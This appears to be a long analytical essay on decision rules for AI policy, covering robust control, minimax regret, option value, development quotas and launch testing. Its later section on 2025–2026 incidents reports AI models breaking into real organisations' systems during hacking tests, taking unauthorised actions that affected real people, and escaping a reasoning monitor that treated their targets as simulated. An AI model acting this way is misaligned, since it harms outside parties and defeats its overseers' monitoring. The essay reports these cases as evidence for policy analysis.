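Safeguarded development has a higher expected value than a halt at any probability of catastrophe below about 15.4 percent, so it is the better choice if the probability lies between 0.1 and 10 percent. The choice between safeguards and full speed is harder, because their break-even point of 1.27 percent falls inside that range.

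One response, which Sunstein calls arbitrary, is to treat every probability in the range as equally likely. The average does depend on how we spread our belief. It is about 5 percent if we spread it evenly over the range, but about 2 percent if we spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as 1 to 10 percent.

Two other rules use only the lowest and highest probabilities in the range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed calculating each option's expected value at the probability least favourable to it, then choosing the option with the highest result. Under minimax regret, we calculate how far each option could fall short of the one that would have been best if we had known the true probability, then choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

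| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 10% (worst case) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 97.9 | −110 | 138 |
| Safeguarded development | 79.5 | 28 | 18.4 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 97.9 |

Safeguards are the better choice under both rules. The largest regret from choosing full speed is 138 points, at 10 percent, while the largest regret from choosing safeguards is 18.4 points, at 0.1 percent.

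Farber describes a compromise in which the decision-maker takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected values, with weight α on the worst. With these numbers, the rule favors safeguards whenever α is above about 0.12, so even a strong optimist would probably choose them. Unlike maximin, this rule also guards against losing the benefits of the best case.

The agreement is less impressive once we vary the range. The table keeps the lower end at 0.1 percent and changes the upper end.

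| Highest probability considered | Worst-case expected value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full speed | Full speed |
| 2% | Safeguards | Full speed |
| 10% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 20% | Halt | Safeguards |
| 50% | Halt | Halt |

Under either rule, someone who used the middle half of the superforecasters' answers, from about 0 to 1 percent, would go at full speed, while someone who used the middle 90 percent of the AI researchers' answers, from 0 to 70 percent, would halt. Most of the argument is therefore about whose estimates to include, which is another form of Gardiner's question about realistic threats. Worst-case expected value is especially sensitive to this choice, because one very high estimate is enough to change the decision. Robust control avoids a sharp cutoff by giving probabilities gradually less weight as they become more extreme.

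The result of minimax regret also depends on how we measure regret. The calculation above measures it against the true probability. If we measure it against what actually happens, the largest regret for full speed is 2,080, because a catastrophe might occur that safeguards would have prevented. The largest regret is 2,000 for safeguards and only 100 for a halt, so the rule recommends halting however unlikely the catastrophe is, which is the same fault that maximin has. Measuring regret against the probability is better suited to AI policy, since it at least gives a safeguard credit for lowering the risk.

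### Outcomes worse than extinction

All these rules treat extinction as the worst outcome, but a future in which billions of people suffer for millions of years would arguably be worse. Taken literally, maximin would then favour extinction, because only a world without people rules out that future. Almost nobody would accept this conclusion, which is a strong reason to reject maximin as a general rule.

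A much weaker aversion to risk can cause the same problem. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes between being pessimistic because we don't know the probabilities and caring more about bad outcomes. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the second attitude to four possible futures, measuring the value of each in years of extremely happy life.

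| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | about 99.9% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

Pettigrew supposes that a donation to secure humanity's future would add three times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one. Expected value favours the donation, but he prefers a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a risk-averse person gives extra weight to worse outcomes. In his version, the chance x of getting at least a given value counts as xⁿ, where n is above 1. With n = 1.5, a birdwatcher would value seeing 35 new species for certain about as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

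At that modest level of risk aversion, a small change in the probability of the miserable future counts about 1,000 times as much as an equal change in the probability of the happy one. Securing humanity's future then looks worse than doing nothing, and hastening a painless extinction looks better than either. Pettigrew presents this as a problem for people who base their ethics on the long-term future. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he takes no position on what to conclude.

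He questionably assumes that hastening extinction removes equal amounts of probability from the other three futures, even though he considers the happy one 1,000 times as likely as the miserable one. This cuts the chance of the miserable future by a fifth, but the chance of the happy one by only one part in 5,000. There is no obvious reason why extinction would prevent misery so selectively. If it reduced all three in proportion to their probability, nearly all the loss would fall on the mediocre future, and hastening extinction would be worse than doing nothing even with n = 1.5.

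Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should still choose cautiously on behalf of those who do. He imagines eight climbers roped together, three of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury, and thinks the leader should turn back. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a simpler explanation, which is that we have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Häggström had the same concern about AI. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so there is no fixed set of future attitudes to consult.

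Their most practical reply is that anyone who fears a miserable future should work to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a good future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. This is convincing, and it means AI policy has to consider dangers besides extinction.

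Some safeguards, such as putting advanced AI under the control of a few people, could make extinction less likely but a lasting tyranny more likely. The median expert on the 2026 panel sees a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. In the three-option example, safeguards are worth 11.6 points more than full speed when the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent. They would lose that advantage if they also added a 0.06 percent chance of an outcome ten times as bad as extinction.

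## How does robust control guard against a wrong risk estimate?

A decision-maker using robust control starts from one best estimate of the risk and works out how much worse each option would look if that estimate were wrong. Control theorists, who design rules for steering machines and other systems, developed the method because their models are never exact. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. In their version, an imagined opponent worsens the probabilities after the decision-maker picks an option, but incurs a penalty for each change.

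### Charging the opponent

The charge depends on relative entropy. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes this as a measure of how far an alternative can be from the original model before we dismiss it as implausible. If pᵢ is the best estimate of the probability of outcome i, and qᵢ is the opponent's version, relative entropy is

R = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

To calculate R, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely the opponent has made each outcome, then average these logarithms using the opponent's probabilities. R is zero if the opponent changes nothing. Raising a 1 percent risk to 2 percent gives an R of about 0.004, and raising it to 10 percent gives about 0.144, or 37 times as much.

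The decision-maker sets a price, θ, for each unit of relative entropy. An option whose outcomes have values Vᵢ then gets the score

minimum over q of [Σ qᵢVᵢ + θR]

The opponent wants this total to be low, and so keeps worsening the probabilities until any further fall in expected value would be smaller than the extra charge. Calculus gives the stopping point:

qᵢ = pᵢ × e^(−Vᵢ/θ) / E[e^(−V/θ)]

Here E means the average under the best estimate. Bad outcomes have low values of V, so they become more likely. Putting these probabilities back into the score cancels the terms in V and leaves

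−θ ln E[e^(−V/θ)]

The decision-maker chooses the option for which this is highest.

In the three-option example, take p = 1 percent and θ = 1,000:

Full speed: −1,000 × ln(0.99e^(−0.1) + 0.01e²) = 30.8

Safeguarded development: −1,000 × ln(0.9975e^(−0.08) + 0.0025e²) = 62.6

Halt: 0

Full speed had a slightly higher expected value than the safeguards, 79 points against 74.8, but the safeguards score clearly higher under robust control. At full speed, the opponent raises the risk from 1 to 7.6 percent, which lowers the expected value to −60. Adding the opponent's penalty of about 91 points gives the score of 30.8. With safeguards, the opponent raises the risk from 0.25 to about 2 percent, which lowers the expected value only to 39.

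| θ | Full speed | Safeguards | Halt | Full-speed risk after the opponent's change | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 79 | 74.8 | 0 | 1% | Full speed |
| 10,000 | 76.7 | 74.2 | 0 | 1.2% | Full speed |
| 2,000 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 0 | 2.8% | Safeguards |
| 1,000 | 30.8 | 62.6 | 0 | 7.6% | Safeguards |
| 500 | −152 | 6.8 | 0 | 40% | Safeguards |
| 400 | −325 | −69 | 0 | 66% | Halt |

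A very high θ penalizes any change by the opponent so heavily that the rule returns to expected value, as *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes. As θ falls towards zero, the rule approaches maximin. Safeguards are the best choice when θ is between about 485 and 4,570, a range wide enough that two people with quite different amounts of doubt could still agree on them.

The same formula describes someone who is sure of the probabilities but has a particular dislike of risk, known as exponential utility. That person would make the same choices as someone who doubts the model, so a sceptic might call this risk aversion under another name. But the two would have different reasons to change their minds, because doubt about a model should shrink as evidence for it builds up, while a dislike of risk is a matter of taste.

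### How much doubt is reasonable?

That difference suggests a way to set θ. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Hansen and Sargent's penalty picks out the models that are hard to distinguish from the best guess using the available data. If the data would already have ruled out the opponent's probabilities, θ is too low.

This works well for events that happen often. Suppose an engineer thinks a process fails in 1 percent of runs, and the opponent proposes 7.6 percent. After 44 runs without a failure, the evidence favours the engineer's figure by more than 20 to 1, so there is little reason to keep planning for the opponent's.

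The 1 percent in the three-option example applies to a single run. A safe run would be only 1.07 times as likely if the risk were 1 percent as if it were 7.6 percent, and only twice as likely as if it were 50 percent. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Data therefore can't set θ for an event that nobody has observed. Kapoor and Narayanan gave the same reasons for distrusting the risk estimates themselves.

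Hansen (2026) suggests two more practical methods in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, a set of workshop slides. One is to vary the penalty and see when the decision changes. The other is to check whether the worst-case probabilities a penalty implies are worth worrying about. Someone who thought no full-speed risk above 10 percent was credible would set θ at about 876 and choose the safeguards. These worst-case probabilities show where a mistake would do the most damage. Hansen stresses that they are not what the policymaker believes.

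Looking at them also helps avoid counting the same worry twice. With θ at 1,000, the opponent multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about eight. Someone who starts from the AI researchers' median of 5 percent would plan for 30 percent and choose a halt. Someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would plan for 3 percent and find full speed and safeguards almost tied. The first person may already have added some caution to the 5 percent, in which case θ should be higher. Robust control doesn't settle which starting estimate is best.

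The right θ also depends on the stakes, because the opponent's effect grows exponentially with the size of the loss. If catastrophe were worth −4,000 instead of −2,000, a θ of 1,000 would multiply the odds of catastrophe at full speed by 60, giving a risk of 38 percent, and the best option under the rule would be a halt. Under expected value, the same change would only move the choice from full speed to safeguards. Anyone who raises their estimate of the loss but keeps θ fixed will become extremely cautious without learning anything new about the probabilities.

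*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) points out that this penalty treats every kind of error alike, which suits a researcher with no view about which part of the model is likely to fail. In the three-option example, the opponent multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about eight with or without safeguards. The safeguards still cut the risk by almost three quarters, so the rule makes little allowance for the possibility that they don't work.

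Hansen recommends considering one source of doubt at a time to see which matters most. If the decision-maker trusts the 1 percent risk at full speed and doubts only the safeguards, full speed keeps its expected value of 79 and the safeguards score 62.6, so full speed is the better choice. A developer who cites uncertainty to justify a particular safeguard therefore has to say whether the danger or the safeguard is more in doubt, because doubt about the safeguard is a reason to reject a safety tax, while doubt about the danger is a reason to accept one.

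### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Regulation is also difficult because the company building a system usually knows more about it than the government does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is learning or how quickly. They look for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer knows.

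In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and no one knows which at the start. A firm chooses how far to develop it and can't undo that development. The firm learns privately about the danger as it proceeds. It is also more willing to take risks than society, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm, keeps an unusually large part of the gains or is racing other firms.

In their 2024 version, the regulator does best with a fixed fee and a hard quota. The firm pays the fee once to take part, develops the technology with no further tax and must stop at the quota. A tax or subsidy on each extra step could distort the firm's decision about when to stop. Without one, the firm stops before the quota only if it learns something bad enough to deter even a risk-taker, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would also want to stop.

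The case for a hard limit comes from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the firm becomes confident enough that the technology is safe to continue developing it, but not confident enough for society to want it to. Here is one of their examples, adapted with made-up numbers. Each unit of development earns the firm 1 point if the technology is safe and loses it 1 point if it is harmful. Society gains and loses the same amounts, but a harmful technology developed to level l also does extra damage of 0.1 × l². Both the firm and society start 60 percent confident that the technology is safe, and development can reach level 100.

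Suppose the regulator charges a tax of 0.5 points per unit. At 60 percent confidence the firm expects to earn only 0.2 points per unit before tax, so it doesn't develop the technology at all. Now suppose the firm runs tests that either prove the technology harmful or raise its confidence to 76 percent. If it passes, the firm expects 0.52 points per unit, which just covers the tax, so it goes all the way to level 100. Society then expects

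0.52 × 100 − 0.24 × 0.1 × 100² = −188

With the same information, society would have stopped at about level 11. Before the tests, the expected loss to society was about 148 points, allowing for the 21 percent chance that the tests would stop the project. Society would have lost nothing without any tests, so in this case learning a little from tests was worse for society than not testing at all.

If the tests had made the firm 99 percent confident, society would also have wanted it to go to level 100 and would have expected to gain 88 points. The regulator can't tell the two firms apart, because both pay the tax and continue. Raising the tax a little doesn't solve the problem, since in the worst case the firm is again just confident enough to pay. A tax that rises steeply enough with each further step works, because eventually even a very confident firm would lose money by continuing. The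 hard quota is the extreme form of such a tax.

This kind of optimism is natural when the harm would be sudden and extreme, because each stage that passes without a disaster makes the firm more confident, and that confidence is partly justified. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore argue that the possibility of learning shouldn't reassure anyone if the firm is free to act on weak evidence. They are responding to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who says the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience.

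The November 2025 version drops the fixed fee and sets a tighter limit. The regulator in the 2024 version counts the fee as a gain, so it allows more development to collect it. With the numbers above, the 2024 rule sets a fee of 1 point and a quota at level 5, where society expects to gain nothing apart from the fee. The 2025 rule sets the limit at level 2.5, which is best for society given 60 percent confidence, and guarantees society an expected gain of at least 0.25 points whatever the firm learns. The 2025 version is a better guide for dangerous technologies, where revenue is a minor concern.

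A guarantee of 0.25 points is small compared with the 88 points that society could gain from a technology that was almost certainly safe. The regulator can recover much of the difference by learning for itself. If its own confidence rose from 60 to 90 percent, and it expected to learn nothing more, it should move the limit from level 2.5 to level 40. If it becomes more worried, it should tighten the limit. A government that can test AI systems competently therefore gives up less capability for the same protection.

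Koh and Sanguanmoo also explain why the regulator shouldn't pay firms to continue within the limit. Other rules can offer the same worst-case guarantee, but the simplest of them subsidise further development, and a subsidy makes a firm slower to stop when it gets bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products under lighter rules and within set limits. More than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology by 2020. The resemblance is partial because firms can usually choose whether to join a sandbox, while the model requires a limit that no firm can exceed.

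A follow-up, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), allows for learning that comes with time alone. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by capping how far development may have gone by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that develops more slowly than the cap allows doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can still stop if bad news comes later. The paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

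These rules protect the regulator from what the firm might know, but not from errors in the regulator's own risk estimate. The limit of 2.5 assumes that 60 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the technology is safe. If the evidence supported only 50 percent, society would expect to lose from any development, and the right limit would be zero. A cautious regulator could apply Hansen and Sargent's method to its own estimate before setting the limit.

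### Doing well enough in many scenarios

All of these methods start from one central estimate. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* quotes the economists Levin and Williams warning that the robustness of such rules "may be somewhat illusory". They were writing about central banks, which don't know which of several very different models of the economy is right. Small changes to one model may never produce any of the others. AI poses the same problem if one group of experts expects a gradual and manageable transition while another expects a sudden loss of control.

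Robust satisficing does not require a central estimate. The decision-maker lists many plausible scenarios, decides what result would be good enough and picks the option that achieves it in the most scenarios. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, built a planning method around this idea. Robalino and Lempert compared taxes and subsidies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They found that adding subsidies to a carbon tax could help if, for instance, people's preferences differed and they learned about new technologies by adopting them.

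Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether this is a sound rule for decisions about the long-term future. They share its motivating worry, that the best policy under one estimate could be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. They also think the rule avoids a fault in alternatives such as worst-case expected value, which ignore moderate estimates.

However, a rule that counts scenarios may bring back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say that an option does well in "most" scenarios, we have to decide how much each one counts. If we give equal weight to a 1 percent and a 9 percent risk of catastrophe, we have in effect settled on 5 percent, and could simply maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights aren't probabilities if no single estimate in the range is correct, though they aren't sure this reply succeeds.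 The reply fits badly with the way planners talk about "unknown" probabilities, which suggests that a correct one exists. It fails when the planner counts possible futures instead of probability estimates, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

They then ask why the test should be "good enough" instead of "best", and answer by treating each probability estimate as a voter. Suppose 40 percent of the voters prefer a carbon tax alone and 60 percent prefer a tax with subsidies. The tax with subsidies wins, but if we split it into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30 percent and the tax alone will win. If voters can approve every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will approve the other too, and the split does no harm. AI policy has the same problem, since anyone can divide "safeguarded development" into dozens of similar plans.

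This argument works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed. RAND's planners usually judge an option by how far it falls short of the best one available, so adding an option can change which of the others pass. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

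Robust satisficing avoids the difficulty of choosing θ, but it requires choosing a standard, which is also difficult and can decide the result. In the three-option example, suppose the full-speed risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. If the standard is an expected value of 50, full speed meets it at risks up to 2.4 percent and safeguards meet it up to 5.8 percent, so the rule picks safeguards. If the standard is 75, full speed meets it up to 1.2 percent and safeguards only up to about 1 percent, so the rule picks full speed. If the standard is zero, safeguards and a halt both meet it across the whole range, and the rule can't choose between them.

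Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict on the method. They note that it was too new to have a track record on decisions with consequences over many decades, and that other voting systems might do better than approval voting. For AI policy, the most useful part of the method may be testing a plan against very different scenarios, which planners can do whichever rule they use to make the final choice.

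### Outcomes missing from the best guess

Robust control can't protect against an outcome that the original model leaves out. The opponent multiplies each probability by some factor, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Formally, giving any positive probability to an outcome that the best guess rules out makes relative entropy infinite, so the opponent can never do so.

The three-option example has such a gap because it assumes that a halt carries no risk. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) notes that regulation can bring countervailing harms. If a halt left the 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe considered earlier, it would be worse than safeguarded development at every value of θ. Robust control would not have revealed this, because lowering θ only makes the supposedly safe option look better.

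Adding a small probability for everything anyone can imagine creates the opposite problem. Suppose safeguarded development also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth −20,000, such as a permanent tyranny. This would lower its expected value by about 0.02 points. With θ at 1,000, however, the opponent would raise the chance of tyranny to 99.8 percent, and the score would fall from 62.6 to about −6,200. Changing an outcome's probability from zero to one in a million can therefore make it dominate the score. When a decision depends on such a change, the decision-maker needs independent evidence that the outcome is possible, because choosing θ can't provide it.

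## Is it better to slow down or to learn by using AI?

Every rule so far is for making the decision now, with the evidence available. But evidence about AI keeps arriving, and a decision-maker who waits for it may avoid a serious mistake. Economists disagree about how much we would learn by waiting, because some dangers may be discovered only when people use the technology.

### The value of keeping a choice open

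Suppose that in the three-option example the risk at full speed is really either 0.1 or 10 percent. For it to average 1 percent, the lower figure must have a chance of 10 in 11 and the higher one a chance of 1 in 11. Someone who has to choose today has only the average to go on, so they choose full speed and expect 79 points. Someone who can find out the true risk first would go at full speed if it is 0.1 percent, which is worth 97.9 points, and use safeguards if it is 10 percent, which is worth 28. Before they find out, this plan is worth

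10/11 × 97.9 + 1/11 × 28 ≈ 91.5

The whole gain of 12.5 points comes from the bad case, which has a 1 in 11 chance of occurring. In that case, knowing the risk raises the result from −110 to 28, an improvement of 138 points. Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the plan's value by less than 12.5 points, or about 14 percent.

Economists call this gain quasi-option value, or option value for short. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in a 1974 paper on preserving the natural environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. The same happens in the example above, where the average risk of 1 percent favours full speed but hides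 the one case in which full speed is a disaster.

According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, a decision that can't be undone and an opportunity to learn more. If a developer could start at full speed and add safeguards later without having run any extra risk, there would be no reason to wait. The information must also be able to change the decision. If the two possible risks were 0.5 and 1.2 percent, full speed would be the best choice either way, so finding out which was true would be worth nothing.

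Information is rarely perfect, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less accurate. Suppose a test can tell the two risks apart four times out of five. Waiting for the result and acting on it is worth about 85.7 points, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that value by less than about 8 percent.

Going ahead immediately can be right even when the decision is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) defended the 1974 result against a critic and stressed that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed otherwise. In their simple model, immediate development is right whenever the benefit of starting now exceeds the expected loss that waiting could avoid. In the three-option example, that expected loss is the 12.5 points.

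### The case for a slow start

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back. In their example, secondary schools may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

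Write O and N for what a sector produces with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N for how fast each grows, and ρ for the discount rate. The damage after a disaster is δ times N, so a more capable technology does more harm. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be stuck. The expression in brackets is the loss from being stuck forever. Its first term is the output the old technology would have produced, and its second is the damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

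Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls over time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, it starts at 20 percent and drops to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The least harmful sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow increasingly quickly as confidence grows. Damage in the example ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched could not switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

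A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. At 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. After 30 years under the rule, about 29 percent of sectors would use the slower-growing technology, but only 14 percent the faster-growing one. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Potential damage grows along with capability, and a short delay in reaching a very rich future loses only a small part of its value.

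The size of this effect depends on the term 1/(ρ − g_N). With a discount rate of 4 percent, it is about 71 when growth is 2.6 percent and 500 when growth is 3.8 percent, because at the higher rate damage grows almost as fast as it is discounted. The model assumes this growth continues forever, but the forecast behind these figures only runs to 2040. The model also assumes the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so waiting never slows progress. Both assumptions favour delay, so the 60-year figure is better read as an illustration than as advice.

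The result also reverses if the damage in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output there. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner, so the original result applies to severe harms and not to AI's ordinary faults.

Without regulation, firms would switch to AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Taxes tailored to each sector would solve both problems but require a lot of information. A simpler rule lets sectors with low potential damage choose when to switch and bars the most dangerous ones from switching until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation.

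### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They do this for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

Environmental economists had argued about the same assumption forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann called learning dependent if only development can produce it, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They called learning independent if it happens without development. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest, and cutting it down would teach them nothing. Fisher and Hanemann thought learning was independent in most environmental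 decisions, but they accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, thinks AI is often more like the oil. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a society that doesn't adopt AI can't discover the harm this way. He compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have the same chance of discovering the harm at any level of adoption.

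Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and does damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that a lab would discover a real harm four times out of five. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
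|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, AI does more harm than good on average, so without learning it is best not to adopt it. If adoption is reversible, however, society should adopt AI everywhere. Society has an expected loss of 0.05 in the first period, but it learns whether AI is harmful, and the 65 percent chance of a safe benefit in the second period is worth far more than that loss. If adoption is irreversible, the best plan is a large but partial trial. In all three rows, society should wait for the lab's results if the lab is good enough.

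Gans's case for learning by use is most convincing when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm can pass laboratory tests on volunteers and might still change how millions of people behave once everyone uses it. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then help them later by tutoring them individually. No test before release would show whether the later benefit outweighs the early harm.

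The argument for learning by using AI is much weaker when the risk is extinction. It works in Gans's model because society survives the first period's damage and can then scale back. Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, and one safe run at full speed is weak evidence that the risk is low. People can learn of the danger from use in time only if the same fault causes smaller accidents first.

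Even for lesser harms, Gans doesn't recommend unrestricted adoption. His June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman name early adoption in a few sectors as an important subject for future work. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limits on development also fit this compromise, since they let a firm learn as it goes but stop development at a level the regulator sets.

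### Launching after passes and waiting after failures

Safety tests let developers learn about a dangerous system without releasing it. In most of the models in his 2026 paper, Bostrom looks for the best date to launch superintelligence. When he adds tests, the answer becomes a policy in which the developer launches once enough tests have gone well and keeps working while they go badly.

The developer in this model doesn't know how dangerous its system is. When the system is first built, the chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. The developer tests the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and the probability that the system fails the test equals the risk at that moment.

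The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. After each result, the developer compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more safety work and another test. A fixed launch date has to be a compromise between safe and dangerous systems, so people wait longer than necessary for the benefits of a safe system, and the developer may still release a dangerous one too soon. In Bostrom's results, testing sometimes brings the expected launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, and it improves the expected outcome in both cases.

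These tests are weak by design. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass does little to tell them apart. If the risks stayed fixed, even ten passes would favour the safer system by only about 3 to 1. Bostrom describes the tests as better at distinguishing "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones.

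One such test adds little in the three-option example. If the true risk is 10 percent, the test misses it nine times in ten. A plan to go ahead after a pass and use safeguards after a failure is worth 80.2 points, compared with 79 for going ahead without testing. A series of 22 independent tests would catch the 10 percent risk about nine times in ten, rarely give a false alarm and raise the plan's value to about 90 points.

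But real tests are unlikely to be independent. If a developer has overlooked some kind of situation, all 22 tests may leave it out, and passing them all would give no evidence of how the AI would behave in it. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, and a developer racing against rivals may not be.

### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest

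Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the company found and stopped attackers who were misusing its models. A team that investigates real misuse discovered them. This supports Gans, because the danger came from people actively looking for ways around the safeguards, and testers can't anticipate everything such people will try.

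The incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that the exercise had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January.

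In a later assessment, Anthropic said its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but its tests now include one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the model involved. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It is less clear what they would do in a real situation.

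Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this time the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and is adding real-time monitoring to its tests.

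On the main point these cases support Gans, since the models had to encounter the real world before anyone saw the problem. But Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven test runs in total, and no customer was using the models at the time. Fisher and Hanemann had asked how much development is needed to produce the information. For this danger, a handful of runs was enough. Releasing the models to millions of people wasn't necessary to discover it and would have added risk.

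Experience also does not automatically produce knowledge. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The company later searched about 481 million records. It also found that one of its new monitoring tools, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour, would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Gans assumes that wider use makes harm more likely to be noticed. In practice, that depends on whether someone is looking for it, and wider use also produces more records to search.

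Anthropic took the incidents as a reason to support a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, so that research on testing could catch up. A slowdown is compatible with Gans's experiments as long as developers use the extra time to run limited trials under realistic conditions. A pause in which nobody ran or studied advanced models would teach much less. However, all of these incidents were small enough to recover from. They are good evidence about dangers that give a warning, but they reveal little about a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

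### What waiting can lose for good

Delaying AI has irreversible effects, because people who die in the meantime cannot be brought back, and this complicates the usual use of option value as an argument for caution. At the death rate Bostrom cites, about 62 million people would die each year, though it is uncertain how many of them AI would have saved or how soon.

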